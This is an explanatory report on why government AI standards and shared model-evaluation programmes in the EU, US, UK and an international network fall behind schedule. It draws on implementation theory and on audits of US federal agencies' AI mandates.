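# Why government AI safety standards and shared evaluation programmes stall

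## What government AI standards and shared evaluations are, and what counts as a stall

Since 2023, governments on five continents have set up public bodies to write guidance on good practice for artificial intelligence and to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Standards and guidance set out what developers and testers should do. Evaluations test what a model can do and how easily someone could misuse it. Several governments also run tests together, because companies release the same models in many countries. Many of these programmes started quickly but then fell behind schedule, stopped reporting publicly, changed direction or lost their directors, and some have since started making progress again. The reasons are mostly administrative: how many parties have to agree, who is accountable for the result, how long ministers stay interested, how much the work costs, and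 how far the testers depend on the companies whose models they test.

### Standards and guidance

A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements or methods in enough detail for different organisations to apply them in the same way. A typical example is EN 18286, the first standard for the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. EN 18286 covers a high-risk AI provider's quality management system, meaning its arrangements for governance, documentation and control of a product over its life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among its examples of high-risk uses. A different standard covers how accurate a hiring tool has to be. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight,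 accuracy and cybersecurity.

EN 18286 is also a *harmonised standard*, which gives it legal weight that most standards lack. The Commission starts the process with a formal request that lists the legal requirements to cover. Experts then draft the text in committee, with Commission officials attending only as observers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, adopt and publish the result. The Commission next checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A company that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning regulators must treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. EN 18286 covers the requirements of the Act's Article 17, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital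 regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, which is why some accounts place its publication in July and others in October.

A single agency can write voluntary guidance, take public comments and issue it, and nobody has to follow it. An American example is AI 800-2, a set of recommended practices for automated tests of AI models. In March 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2026), was taking comments on a draft until the end of the month. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, is also voluntary. It helps companies comply with the Act, but following it brings no presumption of conformity.

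### Evaluations and joint tests

An AI evaluation is a structured test of how a model performs on set tasks. The American government's testers run several kinds. Their capability evaluations are automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. Their national security evaluations test for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. Other tests measure how easily an attacker can take control of an *agent*, a model that acts through software tools. According to NIST, the testers built a replica of an office software suite for these tests and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files.

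An evaluation score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. National institutes from ten jurisdictions completed shared guidance on this in 2026, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. The tester first decides what question the evaluation should answer and picks a suitable benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. The tester then chooses the settings under which the model generates its answers and the criteria for scoring them. Two testers who want to compare results need to use the same settings and criteria. The tester also works on *elicitation*, adjusting the approach until the model performs as well as it can, because a weak attempt would understate a danger. Throughout, the tester keeps logs and looks for faults in the test.

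In a joint testing exercise, institutes from several countries agree on the models and tests, run the tests, and compare their scores and methods. The British and American institutes have carried out one such exercise, listed in NIST's news. These exercises are not binding, but they require every participant to have staff, access to the models and freedom to share findings during the same few weeks or months.

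These products are complete at different points, so the test for delay differs too. Agency guidance is complete when the agency issues a final text. A harmonised standard has its legal effect only after the Commission cites it, even if the committee has long had a good draft. A joint exercise is complete when the institutes have a comparison they can publish or at least exchange.

### The institutions

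**The US centre** is the Commerce Department's AI testing body within NIST. The department announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) records. Its present name, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, follows President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre works through voluntary agreements with developers.

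**UK AISI** is a research organisation inside the British government's technology department. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

**The EU AI Office** is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission created it in 2024, and it ran the drafting of the Code of Practice.

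**JTC 21** is the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to draft European AI standards. Its members come from industry, universities and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so the European Commission can request the work and help pay for it but cannot order the experts to agree.

**The Network** brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025.

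### Four signs of a stall

A programme stalls when it misses its planned dates by a wide margin, stops producing output, or loses its original purpose, but nobody formally ends it. An outsider can look for missed dates, no published output, a changed purpose and an unfilled top post.

Missed dates are the easiest sign of a stall to check. The European standards for high-risk AI were due in April 2025, but only one had come out by 21 October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). There is no agreed number of months after which a late programme counts as stalled. For scale, the Commission originally allowed just under two years for the work, and by October 2026 the overrun had reached a year and a half.

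Missing output is harder to interpret. The US centre's agreements with AI companies provide for confidential sharing of test results, so its staff may be working without publishing anything. In November 2026, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Yet the top item on NIST's news list is guidance from the centre, under its newest name, on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The list gives no dates, so the guidance may have come out shortly before Burke's story or after it. Either way, a programme can stall on one kind of output, such as test results, while it continues to produce another, such as guidance.

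Comparing what a programme's founders wanted with what its staff now do can show whether its purpose has changed. The US centre's current duties include evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which is far from safety testing. A programme that takes on extra duties has stalled only if its original work is no longer getting done.

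A vacant top post is the weakest of the four signs of a stall and is best read as a warning, since deputies can keep a programme going for a long time. The US centre went through two choices of director between April and July 2026 (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026; Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and in November it still had only an acting director.

A programme is slow rather than stalled if it has a next step and somebody is working on it. The Network took about two years to complete its first guidance document, but it published a set of open questions in February 2026 and its members kept working through them. A programme also cannot stall before it has begun. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so their absence is a choice about priorities, not a missed delivery.

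Governments also end or cut work through open decisions, which are not stalls because they have a clear date and author. For example, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk.

It is harder to say whether a postponement by law counts as a stall. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies gained more time to comply, but the change did not complete any standards, and JTC 21's programme had still missed its own dates.

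### Starts, stops and restarts, 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Kind | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Start | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI from CEN and CENELEC | European Parliament Research |
| November 2023 | Start | The United Kingdom and the United States announce AI safety institutes | Government announcements |
| 2024 | Start | National institutes found the Network | AISI |
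| February 2025 | New name | UK AISI replaces "Safety" with "Security" | Government announcement |
| April 2025 | Missed date | The first deadline for the European standards passes | European Parliament Research |
| 3 June 2025 | New name | The US centre becomes CAISI | ARI |
| August 2025 | Missed date | The extended deadline for the European standards passes | European Parliament Research |
| February 2026 | Delivery | The Network publishes open questions on AI evaluation | AISI |
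| By March 2026 | Delivery | The US centre releases draft guidance AI 800-2 | NIST |
| April 2026 | Leadership | The Commerce Department picks Collin Burns to head the US centre, then appoints Chris Fall | Mitchell |
| Mid-2026 | Delivery | The US centre completes its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 | NIST |
| Mid-2026 | Delivery | The Network completes its first best-practice guidance | AISI |
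| 8 July 2026 | New timetable | The EU adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI | European Union |
| 12 July 2026 | Delivery | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 20 July 2026 | Leadership | The Commerce Department confirms Fall's resignation | Axios |
| August 2026 | Silence | Congress begins to ask why the US centre has stopped releasing test reports | ABC News |
| 14 October 2026 | Delivery | EN 18286 takes legal effect as a harmonised standard | Digital Policy Alert |
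| 8 November 2026 | Silence | The Associated Press reports that the US centre has no permanent director and is not publishing research | ABC News |
| Late 2026 (undated) | Possible restart | The US centre issues guidance on incident readiness under its newest name | NIST |

### Few cases and tangled causes

There are too few cases for any statistical method to reliably separate half a dozen possible causes of these events. The Network has ten members, a single committee drafts the European standards, and these bodies differ in legal powers, budgets and age.

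Several possible causes also occur at the same time, which makes them hard to separate. Between April and November 2026, the US centre went through two directors, changed its name and stopped releasing test reports, all on a budget of $10 million a year. The changes of director, the new name or the budget might explain why the reports stopped, and so might an instruction that nobody outside the government has seen. The order of events helps a little, because a cause must come before its effect, but several of the dates are too imprecise to establish that order.

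Cases found through news coverage will also include too many failures, because failures get more publicity than finished work. A director who resigns after three months makes national news, whereas UK AISI announced the Network's first finished guidance document in a notice on its own website. A feature that seems typical of stalled programmes may therefore be just as common among steady ones. A small budget or an acting director explains a stall only if programmes that kept delivering had less of the same trouble, or had some way of coping with it.

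## How delay builds up when many parties must agree

A programme can stall even when everyone involved wants it to succeed. Work on a standard or a joint test usually has to pass several *clearance points*, steps at which a separate party must agree before the work can continue. A ministry's lawyers may have to approve a text, or a company may have to grant access to its model. Consultation alone does not create a clearance point, because drafters can proceed without acting on the comments they receive. People who commented on the American draft guidance AI 800-2, for example, could not stop NIST from issuing it.

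*Implementation* (1973), by the American political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, is the best-known account of how clearance points add up. It examines a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California.

### The Oakland jobs programme

The Economic Development Administration, a federal agency, wanted to create permanent jobs for members of minority groups in Oakland. Its main project, described in *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), was to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal. A private company would lease space there, expand and hire minority workers. The money was available, local leaders seemed to favour the plan, and there was little sign of conflict, but several years later almost none of the plan had been carried out.

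Pressman and Wildavsky traced the failure to causes of a "prosaic and everyday character" rather than to a scandal or organised opposition. Many participants had to give approvals and then keep to their agreements. Pressman and Wildavsky counted about 30 decision points, many of which involved several parties, making about 70 separate agreements in total.

People who support a project can still hold it up for ordinary reasons. They may have more urgent work, have to follow a different legal procedure, or like the aim but dislike the proposed way of reaching it. Each reason adds some delay, and the project's managers have to deal with all of them.

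Oakland is weak evidence for a general theory, though. O'Toole points out that Pressman and Wildavsky told a gripping story and fitted an explanation to it afterwards. The case shows that needing many small approvals can stop a well-funded project, but one case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

### Multiplying the chances

Pressman and Wildavsky turned their explanation into a calculation. Suppose a programme needs n parties to agree, and each agrees independently with probability p. If p is 0.90, the first party approves 90 out of 100 such programmes. The second approves 90% of those, which leaves 81, and the third leaves about 73. Each further agreement multiplies the chance by p, so the chance that all n parties agree is pⁿ.

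The result falls quickly as n grows. If a programme needs 70 agreements and has a 99% chance of getting each one, it has slightly less than an even chance of getting them all. With a 95% chance of each, that falls to about 3 in 100, and with a 90% chance, to about 6 in 10,000.

| Chance that each party agrees | Chance that all 8 agree | Chance that all 70 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.0006 |
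| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Cooperation at each link therefore has to be almost perfect. To have a 90% chance of getting all 70 agreements, a programme needs each party to say yes about 99.85% of the time. Hill and Hupe (2025) explain in *Implementing Public Policy* that small deficits otherwise add up to a large shortfall, which Pressman and Wildavsky called an "implementation deficit".

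AI guidance usually needs far fewer than 70 agreements, but even a short document can have more clearance points than its authors expect. Imagine that a national AI institute wants to publish a 20-page guide to testing models for hacking abilities. It might need the following:

1. The institute's director agrees to the scope.
2. An AI company allows the institute to describe tests of its model.
3. An intelligence agency confirms that the text would not help attackers.
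4. The ministry's lawyers approve the wording.
5. The ministry's industry officials agree that the guide places no unfair burden on companies.
6. A partner institute abroad accepts the account of methods the two developed together.
7. The minister's office approves publication.
8. The press office agrees to a date.

If each of the eight parties has a 90% chance of agreeing, the guide has a 43% chance of getting through. Cutting two of the approvals would raise the chance to 53%.

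### Asking again

The calculation assumes that any refusal ends the programme. In practice, a lawyer who rejects a paragraph usually gets a revised one the following week. In a 1982 reply, the political scientist Elinor Bowen used the same probability theory but reached a much more hopeful result by allowing for officials who persist, approvals that are combined into one, and agreements that each make the next more likely.

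A second attempt at each agreement greatly improves the chance of getting them all. If a party agrees 90% of the time, and drafters who are refused can ask again with the same 90% chance, both attempts fail only 1% of the time (10% of 10%), so the chance of getting that agreement rises from 90% to 99%. Over 70 agreements, the overall chance rises from 0.06% to 49%, and a third attempt at each would raise it to 93%. For the eight-step guide, a second attempt at each step raises the overall chance from 43% to 92%.

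Bundling agreements into packages reduces the number of approvals needed. If officials could bundle the 70 agreements into ten packages, each with a 90% chance of approval, the chance of all ten being approved would be about 35%. The 90% figure assumes that people accept a package as readily as a single item, which is often too optimistic. If each package had an 80% chance, the overall chance would fall to about 11%.

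Early consent can also make later consent more likely, because few officials want to be the only one holding up a text that everyone else has approved. Suppose the first two parties on the guide's list each have a 0.90 probability of agreeing, and their support raises the probability for each of the other six to 0.98. The guide's chance of being approved by all eight is then 72% instead of 43%. Drafters therefore have a reason to start with a respected party whose approval others will notice.

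Most of these parties will also deal with each other again, and people are more likely to collaborate when they expect to meet again. An institute that blocks a partner's text this year may need that partner's consent next year. Hill and Hupe conclude from Bowen's objection that game theory, which studies how people choose when their results depend on each other's choices, may suit the problem better than a series of one-off probabilities.

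A second attempt helps as much as Bowen's arithmetic suggests only if the reason for the first refusal has gone away. A company that refuses access to its model because it fears a leak will probably refuse the same request again. Suppose that only half of those who refuse at first can be persuaded, and that each of these has a 90% chance of agreeing the second time. The chance of each agreement then rises from 90% to 94.5% instead of 99%, and the chance of getting all 70 agreements is only about 2%.

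### From refusals to lost months

Asking again after a refusal also takes time, so a programme may finish late even if every party eventually agrees. Suppose each review in the eight-step guide takes three weeks and the parties review the text one after another. With no refusals, the guide takes 24 weeks. If each review succeeds 90% of the time and the drafters try again after each refusal, the average is about 27 weeks. If reviews succeed only half the time, the guide is still nearly always finished, but it takes 48 weeks on average, twice as long as with no refusals.

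A party that gives no answer can do more damage than one that refuses, since the drafters have nothing to revise. Suppose each of the eight parties has a one in ten chance of leaving the text unread for six months. There is then a 57% chance that at least one will. If the drafters go to the parties in turn, this adds almost five months on average. If they send the text to everyone at once, the waits overlap and the average extra delay falls to about three and a half months. However, two parties reviewing at the same time may ask for conflicting changes, and the drafters then have to go back to both.

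All these probabilities are illustrations. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the original model and found no empirical basis for the range of probabilities Pressman and Wildavsky used. He concluded that the model's proof depended on its assumptions and computations, and that the model did not fit implementation processes in general. This is a serious objection to using the formula as a forecast, but the formula is still useful for comparing two ways of organising the same work, such as six approvals against eight. The version with fewer independent vetoes is more likely to succeed, whatever the exact value of p.

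Wildavsky moved away from the idea that a programme should be judged only against its first plan. In a chapter for the second edition, he and the Italian scholar Giandomenico Majone described implementation as evolution, in which a policy and the work of carrying it out shape each other. On that view, some clearance points are worth the delay. For example, an intelligence agency that holds up a testing guide for a month may remove a passage that would have helped attackers.

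A programme can stall even when every party has agreed. Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn, two British scholars, drew up ten conditions for "perfect implementation", which *Policy implementation and financial incentives for nurses in South Africa* uses to study a pay reform. Most concern matters such as money, time and outside events. One condition is that the required resources must be available in combination, so having each of them at some point is not enough.

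A joint testing exercise depends heavily on its participants being ready at the same time. Suppose an institute has an 80% chance of having the staff it needs in a given month, and the same chance of having access to the model and permission to share results. If all these chances are independent, the institute has about a 51% chance of having all three, and two such institutes have about a 26% chance of both being ready, even though neither has refused anything. The organisers can wait for a better month or go ahead with fewer participants.

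### Unclear aims and opposed interests

Delay depends on what the parties must approve as well as how many approvals are needed. Eight officials may quickly agree on a form for reporting test results and then spend a year arguing over which results should keep a model off the market. The political scientist Richard Matland addressed this difference in his 1995 *ambiguity-conflict model*.

Ambiguity means that the goals of a policy, or the means of reaching them, are unclear. Under Matland's definition, conflict occurs when more than one organisation sees the policy as directly relevant to its interests and their views are incompatible. *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait* applies this definition to drug-safety rules. Two agencies with different opinions about a policy that affects neither of them are not in conflict in this sense.

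Matland combined high and low levels of each to get four kinds of implementation. The examples below come from *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*.

| Kind | Ambiguity | Conflict | Example | What mostly decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Eradicating smallpox | Whether the central authority has enough resources |
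| Political | Low | High | Public transit | Who has the power to enforce or block the policy |
| Experimental | High | Low | Head Start, an American programme for young children | Who takes part locally and what they have to work with |
| Symbolic | High | High | Youth employment agencies | Which coalition is strongest in each place |

Delay has a different cause in each row. An administrative programme can usually move again once it has money and people, because everyone knows what to do. A political programme needs someone with enough power to settle the dispute or offer the losers something in return, and more staff would do little to help. Experimental programmes tend to drift because people can interpret a vague aim as they like, and few will complain if the work loses priority. Symbolic programmes can stay prominent and hold frequent meetings for years while the parties disagree about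 what the programme is for.

Voluntary guidance on testing AI models belongs mostly in the experimental row. Its ambiguity is high because testers have not settled how to get a model's best performance or how to interpret the scores. Conflict is low because nobody has to follow the guidance, so a company that dislikes a recommendation can ignore it. *Walking the tightrope* places a Swedish national policy on evidence-based social care in the same row because its goals and means were vague and there was limited conflict over solutions. In such cases the results depend on local resources and people, and vary from place to place. AI institutes are therefore likely to apply the same guidance differently, and some are likely to let the work lapse when other tasks come up.

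Binding rules for high-risk AI start with more conflict. A company that sells hiring software has to pay for whatever the rules require, while groups that represent job applicants want strong protection against unfair rejection. The rules are also ambiguous at first. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The rules therefore begin close to the symbolic row. Each finished standard makes the obligations clearer, which moves the rules towards the political row.

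Making a draft standard more precise can draw more objections and slow agreement. A vague draft lets each side imagine that it will get its way, but a specific number shows who will have to do more to comply. EN 18286, the first European standard published for the AI Act, covers quality management, where companies have experience from other industries. That experience plausibly made agreement easier than it would be on accuracy, although the order of publication alone cannot prove it.

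A document can also move to a different row of the table without any change to its text. If a government makes voluntary test guidance a condition of public contracts, companies that used to ignore it will hire lawyers to argue over it. The EU's Code of Practice falls between the two cases because it is linked to a binding law, which makes its wording matter more to companies than that of ordinary guidance.

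The effect of the number of parties is hard to measure on its own, because binding documents tend to involve both more approvals and more conflict. People demand a say when a text can cost them money. A European harmonised standard needs several approvals, starting with JTC 21's voting stages, while a single American agency can issue voluntary test guidance. The European standards took longer, but either the extra approvals or the greater conflict could explain the delay.

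Two other cases suggest that delay depends on more than the number of parties. The Network has ten members and still finished its first best-practice guidance after about two years. A large group can finish a voluntary text if its members keep meeting and have little to lose by agreeing. The US centre answers to only one government, but it stopped releasing test reports in 2026. A single decision from above can make a small organisation stop publishing, and multiplying probabilities can't identify who made that decision.

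### Agreements that come undone

In both the formula and Bowen's reply, an agreement is settled once someone gives it. Pressman and Wildavsky had noticed that people in Oakland also had to keep to their agreements, and a much larger body of evidence from Ghana shows what can happen when people don't.

For *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects* (*American Political Science Review*, 2017), Martin Williams built a database of more than 14,000 small local public works projects in Ghana, such as schools and latrines. He estimated that one third of projects that start are never finished, and that these use up nearly one fifth of all local government investment. This is puzzling because voters and politicians both like new schools, and a half-built one is of little use to either.

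Williams found that contractors on most unfinished projects in Ghana had done more work than they had been paid for, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Unfinished development projects in Ghana*. This suggests that corruption is not the usual cause, because a contractor who bribed an official, took the money and left without doing the work would have been paid more than the work was worth. Williams also tested whether politicians were favouring particular supporters or areas, and the data did not support that explanation either.

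Williams blames a failure of collective choice. Local politicians share a limited budget and cannot reliably commit to what they will fund later. For example, a council might have ten members who each want a school in their own area, and enough money in the first year to start four. The next year it can afford to finish those four, but the other six members still have nothing to show their voters. They use their majority to start new schools instead, leaving the first four half-built. Each member voted sensibly for their own area, but the council as a whole would have been better off finishing what it began. Williams calls this choice *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that the group makes a plan and later has an incentive to abandon it.

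Something similar could happen in AI standards work, where expert time is often scarce. An institute may have three half-finished guides when a minister asks for a fourth on a new danger. The new guide will get attention as soon as the institute announces it, while finishing an old one may bring little credit. If the experts move to the new topic each time, the institute will stay busy but rarely publish. A committee of volunteers can also leave work unfinished when employers who agreed to lend them for a year want them back.

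At the start, a project leader can ask the parties to guard against this by setting aside staff for the final review as well as the first draft, or by agreeing not to begin another guide until the current one is published. These promises are easier to keep when one person controls the budget than when ten governments each control their own.

The comparison with Ghana has limits. A council that stops paying for a school leaves walls without a roof, whereas testers can use an unfinished draft, and its authors can return to it a year later. Local politicians also compete for votes from particular areas, which committee experts do not. The figure of one third cannot be used to estimate how many AI standards will remain unfinished. Williams's study does provide a tested example of people abandoning useful work that they had agreed to, liked and partly paid for, in a sample large enough to check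 the rival explanations.

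## What audits of government AI mandates have found

AI safety programmes are too few for a study on the scale of Williams's in Ghana, but governments have given their own agencies dozens of smaller AI duties, such as publishing a plan, appointing a responsible officer or listing the AI systems they use. Several research teams have looked for proof that officials carried out these duties. Their audits measure the *implementation gap*, the difference between what a law, order or pledge requires and what anyone can show officials have done.

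Compliance can mean three things here. It is *claimed* when officials say they have done the work, *verified* when an outsider can find evidence of it, and *substantive* when the work achieves what the duty was for. For example, an agency might claim compliance by telling the White House that its list of AI systems is ready. Outsiders can verify that the list exists if the agency posts it online. But the compliance isn't substantive if the list leaves out the system that affects the public most.

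Many of the audited duties concerned the government's own use of AI, while others covered research, staffing, technical standards or plans for regulating AI. None required anyone to test a company's most capable model or to agree on methods with a foreign institute. The audits therefore show how reliably officials carry out AI duties when they need little help from outside government, but they are only indirect evidence about safety testing.

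### Forty-five requirements

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) was the first systematic audit of government AI mandates in the United States. It covered three instruments with the force of law. The AI Leadership Order of 2019 promoted research, technical standards and American competitiveness. The Trustworthy AI Order of 2020 set principles for agencies' own use of AI. The AI in Government Act, also of 2020, was meant to give agencies guidance and expertise.

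The researchers read each text for instructions such as "shall publish" or "shall consider", and recorded who was responsible and any deadline. They then searched public sources up to November 2022 and marked each requirement as implemented, not implemented or unknown. Requirements met late still counted as implemented. A requirement without a deadline or a specific product counted as implemented if public information strongly suggested that officials were carrying it out. If nobody had to report on a requirement and the public record was unclear, they marked it unknown. They excluded one requirement because its deadline had not yet passed, which left 45.

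| Instrument | Requirements | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The study is usually cited for its finding that fewer than 40% of the requirements could be verified. The detailed counts give a lower figure of 12 out of 45, or 27%. (The main text has 11 in one place, but the percentage and the appendix both match 12.)

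For more than half of the requirements, the study could not determine whether agencies had carried them out, so the true implementation rate could be anywhere from 27% to 84%. The lower figure counts only the requirements that the public could confirm were carried out, while the higher one assumes that agencies also carried out every unknown requirement without publicizing it.

Deadlines made failures easier to identify. Of the 26 requirements with a fixed date, agencies had implemented seven and failed to implement seven, and the status of the other 12 was unknown. Of the 19 without a date, agencies had implemented five, and the status of the other 14 was unknown. The share verified as implemented was almost the same in both groups, at 27% and 26%, but all the confirmed failures involved requirements with deadlines. Failure is hard to prove when the requirement is that an agency "shall consider"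 something.

Agencies complied with an act of Congress no better than with a presidential order, missing all four of the AI in Government Act's deadlines. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, had until October 2021 to issue a memorandum on buying and using AI. Agencies then had until April 2022 to publish plans for following it. OMB did not issue the memorandum, which is probably why agencies missed the deadline for their plans.

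Many of the finished items were also late. OMB's separate memorandum on regulating AI came out about 16 months after its deadline, as did a report on cloud computing for AI research. The requirement closest to AI safety standards, a NIST plan for federal work on AI technical standards, went better. NIST published the plan in August 2019, six months after the Leadership Order. It could write the plan largely by itself, and a plan for standards work is much easier to finish than the standards.

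### Plans and inventories

Lawrence and colleagues also tracked two duties that applied to many agencies. The Leadership Order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans describing their authority over AI and any rules they were considering. The plans were due in May 2021, but by November 2022 only five of the 41 agencies that the researchers judged likely to be covered had published one.

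The five plans differed greatly in quality. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that allowed it to regulate AI, more than 32 collections of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of the form. Both departments had complied on paper, so a simple count of compliant departments would not show this difference.

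The Trustworthy AI Order required agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 168 (76%) had no uses listed in any inventory. Some of them may have had no AI to report, but 62% of the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees also had nothing listed. So did 47% of the 49 agencies that an earlier study had already found using AI. This last figure is the best evidence of non-compliance, because these agencies almost certainly had something to disclose.

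Published inventories also had gaps. Customs and Border Protection runs a facial recognition system for travellers and has a public website about it, but its parent department left the system out of its inventory. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no relevant AI uses, although the earlier study had found at least one.

### Why agencies fell short

Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of technical staff and committed leaders, made worse by vague instructions. The Leadership Order covered "implementing agencies", but the White House committee responsible for identifying them never published a list. The researchers asked a committee member and got no answer. Agencies also had to work out for themselves what counted as AI, whether a department should report for its sub-agencies, and whether an agency with nothing to report had to say so.

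The evidence that the instructions were vague is direct, because anyone can read the orders and see what they leave out. Weak capacity is more of an inference, because the study measured what agencies published, not their staffing. The study acknowledges that other explanations are possible. Officials may ignore duties that seem remote from their main work, or wait out a policy they expect the next president to drop. President Trump signed the Trustworthy AI Order in December 2020, after he had lost the election.

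Attention also seems to have mattered. The researchers released their findings in December 2022, and by the time the paper appeared in August 2023, at least eight agencies had posted an inventory or an explanation. They are unlikely to have solved a staffing shortage in eight months. All but one of the late publishers the researchers knew of were agencies whose finances OMB has extra authority over, so White House pressure may have helped.

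### Chief AI Officers and compliance plans

A second Stanford team did a similar audit of newer duties. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) examined President Biden's 2023 AI order and the OMB memorandum that put it into effect. Each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer by May 2024 and, by September, publish either a compliance plan or a written statement that it did not use the kinds of AI covered.

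The researchers searched the public records of 266 agencies and sub-agencies up to 20 October 2024. Only 80 (30%) had publicly named a Chief AI Officer, but 33 of the 35 largest had. Those 35 were the 24 agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, including the main departments, and 11 others with at least 1,000 employees. Thirty of the 35 had published a plan or a statement, eight of them after the deadline.

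Wang and colleagues compare this 86% with the 12% of agencies that had published AI plans under the 2019 order. The comparison overstates the improvement, because the earlier sample included many small regulators and the later one contains only large agencies. In a broader count that treats each department and its sub-agencies as one unit, 55 of 86 (64%) had responded in 2024, which is still a big improvement. OMB had also supplied a template for the earlier plans, so a template alone cannot explain the change. By 2024 the White House was also tracking agencies' responses in one place on AI.gov.

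The plans themselves often lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that published full plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI and 32 described what it should achieve, but only 14 explained how it would do so. Detail was also limited on *generative AI*, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Twenty-five agencies had written internal guidance on it, 14 had set up safeguards, and nine gave details of how the safeguards worked.

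Of the 80 new officers whom agencies had named, 71 held the role alongside an existing post, such as Chief Information Officer, and only the Justice Department had recruited someone from outside government. These figures don't show whether naming an officer improves delivery.

Budget requests are another sign of how seriously agencies took the work. About a third of the 266 agencies mentioned AI in their requests for 2025, and 60 gave it a separate line. The Defense Department asked for $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer. Other agencies that sought money for their AI officers asked for $270,000 on average. Twenty agencies requested staff to support the officer, and none except Defense asked for more than nine people. The Commerce Department, home of the US centre, described AI governance as a "broadly unfunded" requirement. Agencies could have paid for the work from general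 technology budgets, so a missing line does not prove that they spent nothing.

Wang and colleagues concluded from confidential interviews with several officers that short deadlines and a narrow focus on managing risk could encourage "compliance theater", in which agencies satisfy the formal rules without changing much. The audit could not measure how common this was, because it checked for documents and had no way to observe their effects.

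### Government auditors and the record since 2025

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can request internal agency records that university researchers cannot. Its findings have sometimes matched the researchers' findings. In 2023, the GAO also reported that the job category for AI specialists and the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on AI, both required by the AI in Government Act, were unfinished.

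GAO found much better compliance with the 2023 order. Agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it selected for review, which were due by March 2024. The White House claimed that agencies had met every deadline under the order, but outside researchers had more trouble confirming progress from public sources. GAO's results for 13 selected requirements do not prove the White House's wider claim, but they show that agencies can complete work even when little of it is visible from outside.

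In September 2025 GAO published an inventory of 94 AI requirements that applied across the federal government. The founding study listed 45, but it covered only three instruments, so the higher count does not mean that agencies' duties had doubled. The inventory sets out what agencies have to do, not whether they did it.

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum behind the compliance plans. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) report in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that the new version kept AI inventories, human oversight and appeals, but dropped the duties to notify people about AI and to let them opt out. An agency that had never set up a notice system was therefore no longer in breach. Auditors who compare compliance rates before and after such a change need to check that they are measuring the same duties.

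### Britain's algorithm register

The United Kingdom's main disclosure tool is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The government publishes the completed records in an online register. The standard was voluntary at first and became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, but by January 2025 the register held only 33 records. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk.

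A count of records has the same weakness as the early American counts, because nobody outside government knows how many there should be. Thirty-three records would be good if departments had 40 qualifying tools and very poor if they had 400. Departments could make the figure more meaningful by publishing how many tools they had assessed and how many they had decided to leave out.

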